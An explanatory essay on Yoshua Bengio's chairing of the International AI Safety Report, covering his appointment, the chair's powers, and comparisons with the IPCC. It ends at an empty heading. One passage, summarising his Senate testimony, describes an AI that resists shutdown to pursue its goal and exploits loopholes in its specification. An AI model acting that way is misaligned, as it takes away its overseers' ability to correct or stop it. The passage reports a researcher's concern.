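# Yoshua Bengio as chair of the International AI Safety Report: advocacy, consensus drafting and reception by governments

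## What is the International AI Safety Report, and what is a policy entrepreneur?

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring survey of the scientific evidence on advanced artificial intelligence (AI). It covers what the most capable systems can do, what harm they could cause and which methods might reduce that harm. The United Kingdom started it in November 2023, and Yoshua Bengio has chaired it from the beginning. About 30 governments nominate experts to advise on it. Its founding terms rule out policy recommendations.

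Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal and the founder of Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. His field is deep learning, which means training artificial neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. Today's chatbots and image generators are built this way. The Association for Computing Machinery gave him, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, for breakthroughs that made deep neural networks "a critical component of computing", as ACM SIGAI reported in *AI Researchers Win Turing Award* (2019).

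### Dates and names

- November 2023: the countries at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in England, agree to support a shared report on the science. The UK, as host, commissions Bengio to chair it, as Mila announced in *Yoshua Bengio commissioned by the UK*.
- May 2024: the Interim Report appears in time for the AI Seoul Summit. Bengio (2024), in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, credits 75 experts.
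- 29 January 2025: the 2025 Report, the first full edition, appears ahead of the AI Action Summit in Paris in February. Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, counts 96 experts.
- October 2025: Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report First Key Update*, cover the year's gains in AI capabilities and what they mean for several risks.
- November 2025: Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, turn to technical safeguards and risk management.
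- 3 February 2026: the 2026 Report, the second full edition, appears shortly before the AI Impact Summit in India. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, had over 100 contributing experts.

The two Key Updates are short reports published between editions. Bengio explained in the foreword to the first that he added them because the field moves too quickly for one publication a year.

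The series has had three names. In November 2023 it was called the "State of the Science" Report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, where "frontier" meant the most capable models of the day. The Interim Report came out as the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. The 2025 Report took *International AI Safety Report* as its main title and kept the second name as a subtitle. The 2026 edition still lists the UK government's "State of Science" mailbox for enquiries.

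All the published editions cover general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The 2025 Report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental costs as well as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody can easily regain it. For 2026, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of capabilities, and left bias, privacy, copyright and the environment to other bodies.

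### What a scientific assessment does

A scientific assessment is a review of existing research that experts write for decision-makers. They judge how strong the published evidence is and describe where the field agrees, where it disagrees and what remains unknown. Mila described the report commissioned in 2023 in similar terms, saying it would summarise the best existing research and identify priorities for further research, but make no policy or regulatory recommendations.

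Consensus drafting means writing a text that states where experts agree and, what is harder, describes where they disagree without taking sides. For instance, Bengio and his co-writers recorded in 2024 that some experts thought a slowdown in AI progress was by far the most likely course, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. A minister can learn from that sentence how wide a range to plan for, but not which view Bengio holds.

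The International AI Safety Report's lack of policy recommendations is usually defended as a way to protect the evidence. Bengio made this argument himself in July 2026, when he and the journalist Maria Ressa presented the first report of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, a separate body that they co-chair. That report also makes no recommendations, which Mila said was meant to keep the panel's work from becoming politicised.

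The model for the International AI Safety Report is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, set up in 1988. Bengio named it as the inspiration in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a post on his website. The IPCC describes its assessments as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", which would also fit Bengio's commission, although the IPCC follows a different procedure.

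IPCC authors write two drafts and answer in writing every comment that reviewers send on either. The final draft then goes to governments, according to the IPCC (2024), for another round of written comments on the Summary for Policymakers. This short document circulates far more widely than the full chapters. Government delegates then meet the authors in a plenary session and go through the summary line by line until they agree on the text. The IPCC (2024) reserves the word "approval" for this step. It uses "acceptance" for the long chapters, which governments endorse as comprehensive, objective and balanced without debating the sentences. The authors take part in the plenary to make sure that every change to the summary is consistent with the underlying science, but they may also alter an accepted chapter where consistency with the approved summary requires it.

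Governments care about single sentences because the sentences travel. *The Politics of Approval*, a scholarly chapter on this last stage, follows them (*The Politics of Approval*)

 into ministers' speeches, press coverage and the reports of governments and campaign groups, where they shape negotiations. The IPCC's own case for the procedure is that endorsement by governments underpins a report's authority. The price is that a government can keep a line out. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* relays one example from a journalist who followed the talks on the latest synthesis report: Finland wanted the summary to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, Saudi Arabia objected, and the line did not make it in.

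Bengio's report shares the IPCC's ambition but has no plenary in which governments approve the summary line by line. Governments nominate the Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts, but the writers, led by the chair, have full discretion over the content. No delegation could therefore strike out a sentence about, say, loss of control, but a minister who disliked the findings could reject them without going back on an earlier agreement. The report's credibility also depends more on its chair. When critics accuse the IPCC of bias, it can answer that governments with opposed interests approved the summary. Bengio cannot give that answer and has to rely on the quality of the text and his own standing.

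### Kingdon's policy entrepreneur

The political scientist John Kingdon published *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* in 1984 to explain why governments take up some ideas and ignore others that look just as good. His explanation, now called the multiple streams framework, starts from the observation that policymaking is much less orderly than the textbook sequence of identifying a problem, comparing options and making a decision. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis trace the framework to an older theory of organisations as "organized anarchies", in which people have unclear preferences and little time, and drift in and out of decisions.

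Kingdon described three streams in policymaking that flow more or less independently. The problem stream holds the issues that compete for policymakers' attention. The policy stream holds the ideas and proposals that officials, academics and lobbyists develop, sometimes years before there is demand for them. The politics stream includes the national mood and changes of government. Occasionally the three come together, when people are paying attention to a problem, a workable proposal is available, and those in power have a motive to adopt it. Kingdon called this short period a policy window, and most windows close before much has been adopted.

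This joining usually requires a policy entrepreneur, a person who invests time, reputation or money to get governments to take up a problem or a proposal. *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, by Petridou, Sparf and colleagues, quotes Kingdon's own definition of such people as "advocates for proposals or for the prominence of ideas". The second half of that definition matters for Bengio because a person can meet it without promoting any particular law, so long as he works to make governments take a problem seriously.

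Policy entrepreneurs may or may not hold office. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) separates "visible" entrepreneurs, such as lobbyists and advocates, from "hidden" ones, such as analysts and academic researchers. According to Petridou and colleagues, entrepreneurs need a persuasive story about the problem, a solution that is ready before the problem gets attention, and the judgement to act while policymakers are willing to listen. In one of their examples, the COVID-19 pandemic forced health bureaucracies to coordinate more closely, and entrepreneurs used that coordination to start new treatment services for patients with drug addiction, a problem that predated the pandemic.

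A search by DeLeo and colleagues found 334 articles between 2014 and 2022 that engaged seriously with the framework, but critics complain that researchers share its vocabulary without sharing definitions. Petridou and colleagues add that scholars often use the entrepreneur as a leftover explanation when nothing structural accounts for a change. It would be easy to do the same with Bengio by listing what he invested and what governments did afterwards, then treating the first as the cause of the second. The label describes only what a person is trying to do, so showing that he succeeded requires separate evidence.

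### Pielke's issue advocate and honest broker

Kingdon studied how ideas reach the agenda, while *The Honest Broker* (2007), by Roger Pielke Jr., then at the University of Colorado, examines what experts owe the people they advise. Pielke's online series about the book, *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, describes four roles, which he intends as ideal types. The pure scientist does research and stays away from policy. The science arbiter answers decision makers' factual questions, as expert committees commonly do. The issue advocate tries to narrow the range of choices, often to a single preferred outcome. The honest broker tries to clarify or widen the range of choices and leaves the decision to others. Pielke compares the honest broker to a travel website, which lists available flights without telling the customer where to go.

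In the book's closing chapter, Pielke (2007) grants issue advocates a "noble role in any democracy". He objects to advocacy in disguise, where a scientist claims to be merely reporting the science and uses that authority to push a cause. He calls this stealth issue advocacy, and he thinks it does more than anything else to turn science into a branch of politics. *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that Pielke accused even an institution as large as the IPCC of it.

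By these definitions, the International AI Safety Report mixes two roles. Its chapters on capabilities and risks fit the role of science arbiter. Its chapters on risk management come closer to honest brokering, since they describe methods that developers could use or regulators could require, along with the limits of each, and recommend none. Pielke also holds that both roles are very difficult for one person, who has biases and cannot know everything relevant, and that committees perform them best. A committee of 75 or 100 experts might therefore broker honestly even if its chair argues for one course of action on his own time. But he might also influence the committee, since he leads the writing and is responsible for the report.

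### The puzzle

A policy entrepreneur promotes a view, but Bengio was commissioned to produce a report that makes no recommendations. Kingdon's framework suggests why someone with strong opinions might accept such terms. The ban on recommendations kept the report out of the policy stream, where proposals compete, but it could still influence the problem stream, where issues gain governments' attention. A document that governments have commissioned, and that experts they chose have read in draft, can make a risk harder to ignore without recommending a response. For a campaigner whose main complaint is that governments underrate a danger, that may be worth more than another open letter. This influence also gives critics reason to worry, because choosing which risks to describe, and at what length, is itself a means of persuasion.

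The reports address the chair's double position in a disclaimer. Under the disclaimer in the 2024 and 2025 editions, the report does not represent the Chair's views, but the Chair has ultimate responsibility for it. The 2026 Report loosens the first part to "does not necessarily represent".

Bengio has tried to keep the roles apart by saying which one he is speaking in. In Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), published the day the 2026 Report came out, he discussed its findings and said that because progress on safeguards was slow, it was up to policymakers to act. Later in the same interview, speaking as an AI researcher and not as chair, he argued that it was in countries' rational interest to reach an international agreement, and cited the management of nuclear risks as a precedent. The report contains no such proposal.

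## Why did Yoshua Bengio get the job at Bletchley?

Yoshua Bengio had been warning publicly about catastrophic AI risk for about seven months when the UK commissioned him on 2 November 2023. He was already advising the UK government and the United Nations. The UK explained why it considered him suitable but not how it chose him, so any account of its motives has to rely on the dates, the official wording and the people involved.

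### His turn to risk warnings

Bengio's earlier policy work dealt mostly with other harms. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) told US senators that he had contributed to the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI, a statement of ethical principles, and to the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, a body linked to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). He also co-chaired the Canadian government's advisory council on AI. He had tried to draw attention to problems including racial and gender discrimination, AI-enabled weapons and the concentration of power.

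ChatGPT and then GPT-4 changed Bengio's mind about how much time was left. On 29 March 2023 he co-signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. According to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, the signatories asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The Canadian technology site BetaKit reported that Bengio also spoke at a press conference about the letter.

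In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, Bengio wrote that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier. His reasons at this point mainly concerned what people might do with AI. Machines that can pass for human could help someone manipulate an election, and whoever owned the best ones might gain too much power. He thought it important to study AI systems that become harmful against their programmers' wishes, but he gave more weight to harms that people already suffer because those were "much more tangible". He also disagreed with much of the writing on "long-termism", the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions.

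Two months later Bengio signed the Center for AI Safety's starker *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence published on 30 May that put the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. His name is second on the list of signatories, after Geoffrey Hinton's and ahead of the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023) noted that Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton and was head of AI research at Meta, did not sign.

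By his Senate testimony, dated 25 July, loss of control was one of the scenarios that worried Bengio most. He argued that a system pursuing almost any goal may work out that it cannot succeed if someone turns it off, and so may resist shutdown even though nobody designed it to. Developers cannot write down everything they want from a system, and they tend to discover loopholes only after the system has exploited them. They can correct the mistake and try again with a weak system, but Bengio warned that there may be only a few chances with one more capable than people. He had previously expected human-level AI to take between a few decades and a century, but now thought a few years to a couple of decades plausible.

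The UK must have known Bengio's opinions before the summit. At the Senate, he called for licences for companies and people with access to highly capable systems, a register of models trained with large amounts of computing power, and a ban on powerful systems that were "not convincingly safe". He also wanted a treaty and a UN agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes. He praised the UK's AI task force as a good example of how governments could start. In late October, about a week before the summit, he, Hinton and others published a paper asking large technology companies to spend a third of their AI budgets on managing risk, according to VentureBeat's *AI godfathers Bengio and Hinton*.

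### Advisory posts in New York and London

On 3 August 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, announced a Scientific Advisory Board. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio appointed Member of the UN's Scientific Advisory Board* (2023) lists Bengio as a member. The board had seven outside scholars, the chief scientists of UN agencies and two other senior UN figures, according to the UN's announcement as reproduced by the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies. Its remit covered science and technology in general, including AI.

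His UK post brought him much closer to the summit. The Frontier AI Taskforce was a new unit inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), set up to test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. Its first progress report, the UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), announced an expert advisory board on 7 September and listed Bengio first. Another member was Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what their designers intend. Three came from national security, including the director of GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, and one was a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges.

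Eight weeks before the AI Safety Summit began, Bengio sat on the board with its vice chair, Matt Clifford, who was helping to prepare the summit as one of the Prime Minister's two representatives. The Taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, reported to both the Prime Minister and the science secretary. The Taskforce also worked with the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the extinction statement. In his Senate testimony, Bengio had thanked the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, for commenting on the text.

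### The "IPCC for AI" proposals

Bengio's proposals in 2023 were mostly about rules and research funding, while other prominent people backed a panel like the IPCC. On 19 October, in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman, 2023), Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt proposed an International Panel on AI Safety as a practical outcome for the UK summit. Suleyman then ran Inflection AI, a company building large models, and Schmidt was a former chief executive of Google. They argued that politicians did not know what AI could do or how fast it was improving, and needed to learn this before regulating it. Computer scientists would run the panel, not diplomats or political appointees. It would do no research of its own and make no policy proposals, which Suleyman and Schmidt expected would keep it free of conflicts of interest.

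Seven authors, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a fuller version on 27 October. In *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) wanted the panel to deal only with safety and security and leave other questions about AI to other bodies. It would have no regulatory authority and enough stable funding for "complete analytic independence", and it would protect companies' intellectual property so that they would feel able to share detailed information. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an IPCC-like body the same month, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*.

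The heads of AI companies understandably liked this design. Governments needed better information, and a panel without regulatory powers could supply it with little burden on the companies. In the online magazine Spiked, *AI hysteria is out of control* (2023) objected that the experts were the source of much of the alarm, and that the panel's findings would not be impartial if the people making the most extreme claims about AI sat on it. The article appeared nine days before Bengio's appointment, and its objection applies to him more directly than to almost anyone else.

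Trager (2024) warned in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that a commission of this type would struggle because researchers had published so little on advanced AI. When there is little research to draw on, a chair and his writers have to rely more on their own judgement, which makes the choice of chair more important.

Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, adopted the idea in a speech at the Royal Society in London on 26 October. He said the summit should take inspiration from the IPCC, and that he would propose an international panel to report on the state of AI science, with experts whom the summit's participants would nominate (Sunak 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). He did not mention a chair.

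Earlier in the speech, Sunak had read out the extinction statement that Bengio had signed. He then told his listeners not to lose sleep over it, and added that some experts thought AI would never cause extinction. His views on policy were far from Bengio's. He said the UK would not "rush to regulate", because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. A report on the science suited that position because it let him treat the danger as serious and leave legislation for later.

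Guterres announced a 39-member advisory body on AI in New York on the same day, as the United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) shows. The new body, which could easily have looked like a rival to the British project, was to consult the Scientific Advisory Board, on which Bengio sat, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Launches Advisory Board to Support AI Governance*. As chair of the British report, he would give London a link to the UN's work, and most of the UK's announcements a week later mentioned his UN seat.

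### Who appointed him?

On 2 November, the summit's last day, the UK issued several texts about the report, and they differ on who had chosen its chair.

The most formal account of the appointment is the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a statement that the UK made as chair of the summit. It says that the countries at Bletchley agreed "to support the development" of the report. A separate sentence names only the UK in connection with the appointment: "As host of the AI Safety Summit, the UK has commissioned Yoshua Bengio". On this wording, the UK chose Bengio, and his appointment was not part of what the countries agreed.

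The UK government's press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, combines the two steps. According to its summary, countries "have agreed that" Bengio "will lead delivery" of the report. According to the text further down, they have agreed to support him in leading it.

In a third version, the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the other countries only "welcomed the UK's initiative", and DSIT commissioned Bengio to chair "the Report's writing group". The document's introduction is inconsistent with this, since it says the countries agreed to support a report "led by" him. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, made the broadest claim about the panel, announcing that "the whole international community" had agreed to his proposal and that every country had committed to nominate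 experts. He was more careful about Bengio's role, saying that Bengio "has agreed to chair the production of the inaugural report".

Probably the UK chose Bengio, the delegations accepted the choice as part of the package, and the press office summarised this as an agreement by all. Later statements fit that reading. The UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a ministerial statement of 9 November, says "the UK has commissioned" him. Mila quoted Bengio as saying he was honoured to have been "appointed by the UK Government". When the UK government published the finished work, it again said it had commissioned it.

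All the texts of 2 November came from the UK, including those that describe what other countries had agreed. The delegations had jointly signed the Bletchley Declaration a day earlier, but the UK cited it only for a general commitment to building a shared, evidence-based understanding of the risks. The UK government's press release also included comments from eight other governments and the European Commission. Most welcomed the new AI Safety Institute or discussed regulation and testing, and none mentioned Bengio or the report.

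One British department commissioned Bengio, so he could fairly claim international support for the report, but not that the world's governments had chosen him to chair it. A joint appointment by 29 countries and the European Union would have protected him much more, because a government that later disliked his campaigning would have had to explain why it had accepted a man whose views were already on the Senate's record. Other governments had promised to support a report and nominate advisers, and they could do both while treating the chair as Britain's choice. The UK alone was therefore responsible if people thought he was a poor choice.

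The plan for the report also changed in the week between Sunak's speeches. On 26 October he had proposed that a panel of experts nominated by countries should publish it. Under the UK government's statement of 2 November, the national representatives would only advise, through an Expert Advisory Panel, and Bengio would lead the drafting with support from "a diverse group of leading AI academics". His personal views therefore mattered much more than they would have under the original plan.

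### The terms of the commission

The UK gave Bengio a narrow brief to review existing research on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, without producing new material or recommending policy. The report had to appear before the next summit, which South Korea had agreed to co-host within six months. The UK would provide the Secretariat. The panel was supposed to be completely independent, as Suleyman and his co-authors had wanted, so using staff from a single government was an obvious compromise, though quick to arrange.

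The UK partly settled a dispute over which AI risks should come first when it limited the report to frontier AI. According to the UK government's summary of the summit, participants recognised misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability as "particularly pressing". They disagreed about priorities, however, and some described the effects of AI on democracy, human rights and equality as an urgent threat in their own right. Bengio would probably also have chosen frontier AI, but the limit was in the UK's terms for the report, so the UK is at least partly responsible for the initial tilt towards extreme risks that critics see in the project. The 2025 Report went beyond this brief.

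The ban on recommendations suited several parties. Sunak did not want to be told to regulate. The UK's list included governments as different as the United States, China, India and Saudi Arabia, which would have found it much harder to agree on policies than to accept a summary of research. The ban also gave Bengio an answer to anyone who feared that he would use the report to promote licences and treaties.

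### Why the UK might have chosen him

In the press release, the UK said Bengio was "uniquely placed to lead this work" because he was the most-cited computer scientist in the world, the founder of Mila and an adviser to both the UK government and the UN.

None of the press release, the formal statement or the ministerial statement to Parliament a week later describes a competition, a shortlist or a fee. In *Montreal's Bengio to lead international effort to study frontier AI*, published by the Canadian news site The Logic, Hemmadi (2023) reported Bengio's background and LeCun's disagreement with his views, but no rival candidate and no objection from a government. There may still have been rivals or objections, which announcements and same-day news stories would be unlikely to report. A full account of the selection would have to come from DSIT's files or from the people involved.

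Bengio's scientific standing was surely necessary. Governments would have found it hard to take a review of deep learning seriously from someone the field did not respect. But his standing alone cannot explain the choice, because Hinton and LeCun shared the Turing Award with him. Appointing LeCun would have been awkward. He worked for Meta, one of the companies whose products the report would assess, and Sunak had just complained about companies "marking their own homework". LeCun also rejected the fears on which Sunak had built the summit.

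Hinton is a more revealing comparison because he too was a celebrated academic in Canada who had signed the extinction statement, so scientific reputation, nationality and concern about catastrophe don't clearly separate the two. But Bengio also ran a large research institute, had years of experience on advisory councils, and already sat on the Taskforce's board, where Hinton is not listed. These existing ties to the UK team seem to be the best-supported explanation for his appointment. The UK cited them in its own case for him, and the department that commissioned him also housed the Taskforce. They would also have saved time. Sunak named the chair a week after proposing the panel, so unless officials had begun well before the proposal, they needed someone they already knew.

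Bengio's nationality probably helped him less than his distance from the companies. A Canadian may have been easier for both the US and China to accept than an American, but the UK never gave this as a reason. François-Philippe Champagne, the Canadian innovation minister whose advisory council Bengio already co-chaired, cited the appointment as evidence of Canada's leading role in AI governance and told Hemmadi that "Yoshua played a big role here".

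Bengio also agreed with the summit's host about the risks of AI, and this gives critics their best argument. The UK had organised the summit around frontier risks and published its own paper on them, and the Prime Minister had quoted the extinction statement in a speech. The government then asked one of the statement's best-known signatories to assess the evidence. A government that picks a chair who shares its view of the risks can expect a report that takes that view seriously. Some AI scholars thought warnings like Bengio's distracted from bias, discrimination and lost jobs, and they had little reason to think the government had them in mind when it chose him.

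The UK had a reasonable defence for choosing someone with known views. By late 2023 most prominent deep-learning researchers who had thought about AI risk had taken some position on it, so the UK would have struggled to find a famous one without opinions. LeCun's scepticism would have been as much of a prior commitment as Bengio's alarm. Bengio and the UK government also disagreed about the remedy, since he had asked for licences, bans and a treaty, while Sunak argued that legislation should wait. The UK chose a chair who shared its worry, then wrote terms that kept his solutions out of the report. This makes the appointment look less like a reward for an ally, but it doesn't address the concern that his views might affect how the report described the risks.

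### A policy window at Bletchley

Kingdon's framework fits the episode unusually well. ChatGPT and a year of open letters, several signed by Bengio, had brought the problem to governments' attention. A workable proposal, written with the summit in mind, appeared on 19 October, two weeks before it began. The politics came from Sunak, who wanted to make the UK a global leader in safe AI and needed something that the United States and China could both accept. The summit set a deadline, without which the proposal for a panel could have spent years in discussion, as many proposals for international bodies do.

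Several people contributed to the result, so it is hard to credit it to Bengio. He had used his reputation to get governments to worry about AI, which already made him a kind of policy entrepreneur. But Suleyman and Schmidt supplied the proposal that most resembles what Sunak announced, and Sunak decided to adopt it. Bengio's Senate testimony gives no sign that an IPCC-like panel was among his priorities. He had asked for far more than governments were ready to accept. The UK government's summary lists requiring developers to prove their models safe before release among the "more ambitious policies" for later summits. Governments took up the least demanding option, a report, and gave it to someone who wanted them to go much further.

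The day after his appointment, in an interview for *Bengio backs creation of Canadian AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2023), Bengio again called for a licensing system in which companies would have to show that their products were safe or lose the right to sell them. He thought a report without recommendations could still help, because governments "won't be able to regulate something … that they don't master". On this view the report would prepare governments to regulate, whereas Sunak saw the same lack of understanding as a reason to wait. Bengio told Hemmadi that he worried about political pressure of the kind that governments had reportedly put on the IPCC, but thought the six-month deadline would leave less time for interference.

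## What powers did the chair have, and what limited them?

Yoshua Bengio had the final say on the report's scope, authors and wording. Governments could comment on drafts and have their disagreements printed, but they could not overrule him. The UK government set out these powers in a 33-paragraph document, *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety: Principles and Procedures*, published on 1 February 2024.

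Accounts differ on who made these rules. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues wrote in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024) that the UK "unilaterally established the procedures" and gave the chair full editorial control. One co-author, Kwan Yee Ng, was in Bengio's Writing Group. UK officials instead described the rules as "agreed by the Chair and Expert Advisory Panel" on the publication page for the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Both accounts could be true. The UK published the rules on the day it announced the panel, so British officials most likely drafted them and the panel members accepted them on joining, much as other governments had accepted the choice of Bengio.

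### What the chair could decide

Paragraph 17 gives the chair "final decision-making authority" on the report's scope, the membership of the Writing Group and the content, "including wording in the final version". He also appoints the senior advisers and chairs the meetings of the panel that advises him.

Bengio was commissioned to review research on frontier AI, and he used his power over scope early by restricting the Interim Report to general-purpose AI. He thanked the panel for helping to shape the scope before it read a full draft. In a note at the end, he wrote that he was "confident that this was the right decision", although he conceded that the boundary was hard to draw. The decision excluded recommendation algorithms and facial recognition, which, as Pouget and colleagues pointed out, already have large effects on societies.

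Bengio's power to choose the writers probably mattered more than his power over the wording. The Interim Report has 40 pages of citations, by Bengio's count, and no chair can weigh every source, so whoever writes the first draft of a section decides much of what its readers will learn. For the Interim Report, Bengio appointed 16 writers, led by Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center, and a scientific lead, Sören Mindermann, from Bengio's institute, Mila. Most of the other writers worked at universities or at research organisations such as Epoch AI and Brookings. The 26 senior advisers included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the social scientist Alondra Nelson and Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas of the International Monetary Fund. Geoffrey Hinton joined the advisers for the 2025 Report.

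Paragraph 18 required the writers to come from "a range of backgrounds and areas of expertise". Bengio judged whether his own choices met this loose standard, so critics could reasonably hold him responsible for any imbalance among the writers.

### What limited him

Most of the limits are in paragraphs 6 to 11. The writers should evaluate evidence "with objectivity and impartiality" and disclose their sources and the interests of contributors. They should state clearly where experts agree and "where and why" they disagree. Because the field moves fast, they may cite work that has not been peer reviewed, but only if it is of high quality. They should also admit the limitations of the evidence.

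These duties are phrased with "should". Paragraph 11 is worded more firmly, requiring that reports "will be neutral on policy issues and will not make policy recommendations". This limit is also the easiest to check, since anyone can search the text for a recommendation. Impartiality is much harder to check, and under the rules nobody outside the project was responsible for checking it. The panel had no vote, and there was no procedure for removing the chair.

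The duty to report disagreement was probably the best practical protection against a chair with strong opinions. If Bengio had left out the view that progress in AI would slow down, some of the 32 panel members and 26 senior advisers would surely have noticed.

The rules do not restrict what the chair may say or sign in his own name, so Bengio could call for licences while editing a chapter on risk management. Only paragraph 7, on disclosing interests, might have applied to his campaigning. If "interests" includes public commitments to a cause, the reports should have disclosed his.

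They did not, and they disclosed little about anyone else. The 2024 and 2025 editions print an institution next to each contributor's name, and neither lists a declaration of interests in its contents. Bengio's entry gives the Université de Montréal and Mila. Some entries record a change of job. For instance, they note that Paul Christiano advised on the Interim Report before he joined the US AI Safety Institute, and Pascale Fung before she joined Meta. The 2026 Report added LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded to develop safer AI, to his entry (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). An affiliation shows where someone works, but not who funds the employer, what shares the person owns or what they have campaigned for. The reports therefore complied only minimally with paragraph 7.

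The UK had some leverage independent of these paragraphs. It supplied most of the staff, the Crown owned the copyright, and Bengio did not hold the post indefinitely. When the 2025 Report came out, the UK government announced that it and the participating countries had agreed he would continue as chair for 2025. A government that had lost confidence in him could have objected then.

### The panel and the Secretariat

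The Expert Advisory Panel began with 32 members, nominated by 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. Bengio had no say in choosing them. Under paragraph 24, they were to meet at least twice while each report was being developed and give feedback on drafts.

Many of these experts were officials. The United States nominated Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce, and the UK nominated Angela McLean, its chief scientific adviser. China and Germany chose researchers, Yi Zeng and Antonio Krüger. Japan chose Hiroaki Kitano, Sony's chief technology officer. An official on the panel could warn their government about a finding months before publication, which may have made a seat useful even without a vote.

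The UK tended to describe the panel as more powerful than it was. In *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, the UK government press release that accompanied the rules, Bengio promised that the Bletchley countries would "all have a hand in its writing". On its page for the Interim Report, the government wrote that the panel had overseen the work, but under the rules the chair oversaw the work and the panel advised him. Later descriptions are more modest. The Second Key Update of November 2025 stated that the panel "provided technical feedback only" and that neither the panel nor the report endorsed any policy. The change may also have suited governments, since it made the findings harder to present as theirs.

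Members acquired one task that was not in the 2024 rules. According to the July 2025 list of the people advising Bengio, they "will share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries".

A government's strongest option was to leave. The July 2025 list includes an American member, Abby Warren, a lawyer at the Department of Commerce, and the Second Key Update still put the number of countries at 30. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues put it at 29, and the list in the 2026 Report does not include the United States. None of these documents gives a reason.

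The Secretariat's staff came from the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body, and Mila, Bengio's own institute. The 2025 Report names eight people from the Safety Institute and two from Mila. Their duties were formally administrative, but they managed the recruitment of writers, advised Bengio on whom to choose, collated the panel's comments and coordinated the resulting edits. A panel member's objection therefore usually reached the writers through British officials or Mila employees.

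The UK government stated that there was "no industry or government influence over the content" of the 2025 Report. This is hard to accept as written, because government officials on the panel commented on drafts and companies also reviewed them, a contribution the government calls "valuable" on the same page. The UK could more accurately have claimed that neither governments nor companies could force a change.

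### How the IPCC divides the same powers

The IPCC divides up the powers that Bengio held alone. Under its procedures (IPCC, 2013), member governments decide whether to prepare a report and agree on its scope, outline, schedule and budget. Small elected committees called bureaux select the authors, partly from lists that governments supply. Each chapter normally has two to four Review Editors, who may not be authors of the chapter they oversee. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies.

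Delegates from 195 nations took a week to approve the summary of the IPCC's latest synthesis report line by line, according to EcoWatch. *Governmental Approval*, a scholarly chapter on the process, says countries are generally expected not to question an approved statement in other international forums, above all in the UN climate negotiations. The chapter also quotes Sir John Houghton, a senior IPCC figure, who insisted that nobody had changed a summary for political or ideological reasons, a claim social scientists increasingly dispute.

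The two systems are most alike in how they record dissent. Under the IPCC's principles, as reproduced by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2016), members try to reach consensus on a report and, if they fail, "differing views shall be explained and, upon request, recorded". Bengio's rules give panel members much the same right, but only after the chair has settled the dispute.

An IPCC cycle typically takes five to seven years, according to Pouget and colleagues, while Bengio had about six months before the first deadline. They argued that involving policymakers in drafting makes them more likely to accept the findings, but slows the work and may dilute it. They therefore recommended a broad UN report with governments deeply involved and a separate, narrower annual report on advanced AI led by scientists.

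Bengio's panel could not have overruled him even if it had been unanimous. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), which advised on the UN's planned scientific panel on AI, suggested an advisory council that could change the report's language by a two-thirds majority on each amendment. On a panel of 32, that would take 22 votes, so Bengio could have kept a disputed sentence about loss of control only if at least 11 members supported it.

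### "Full discretion" and the disclaimer

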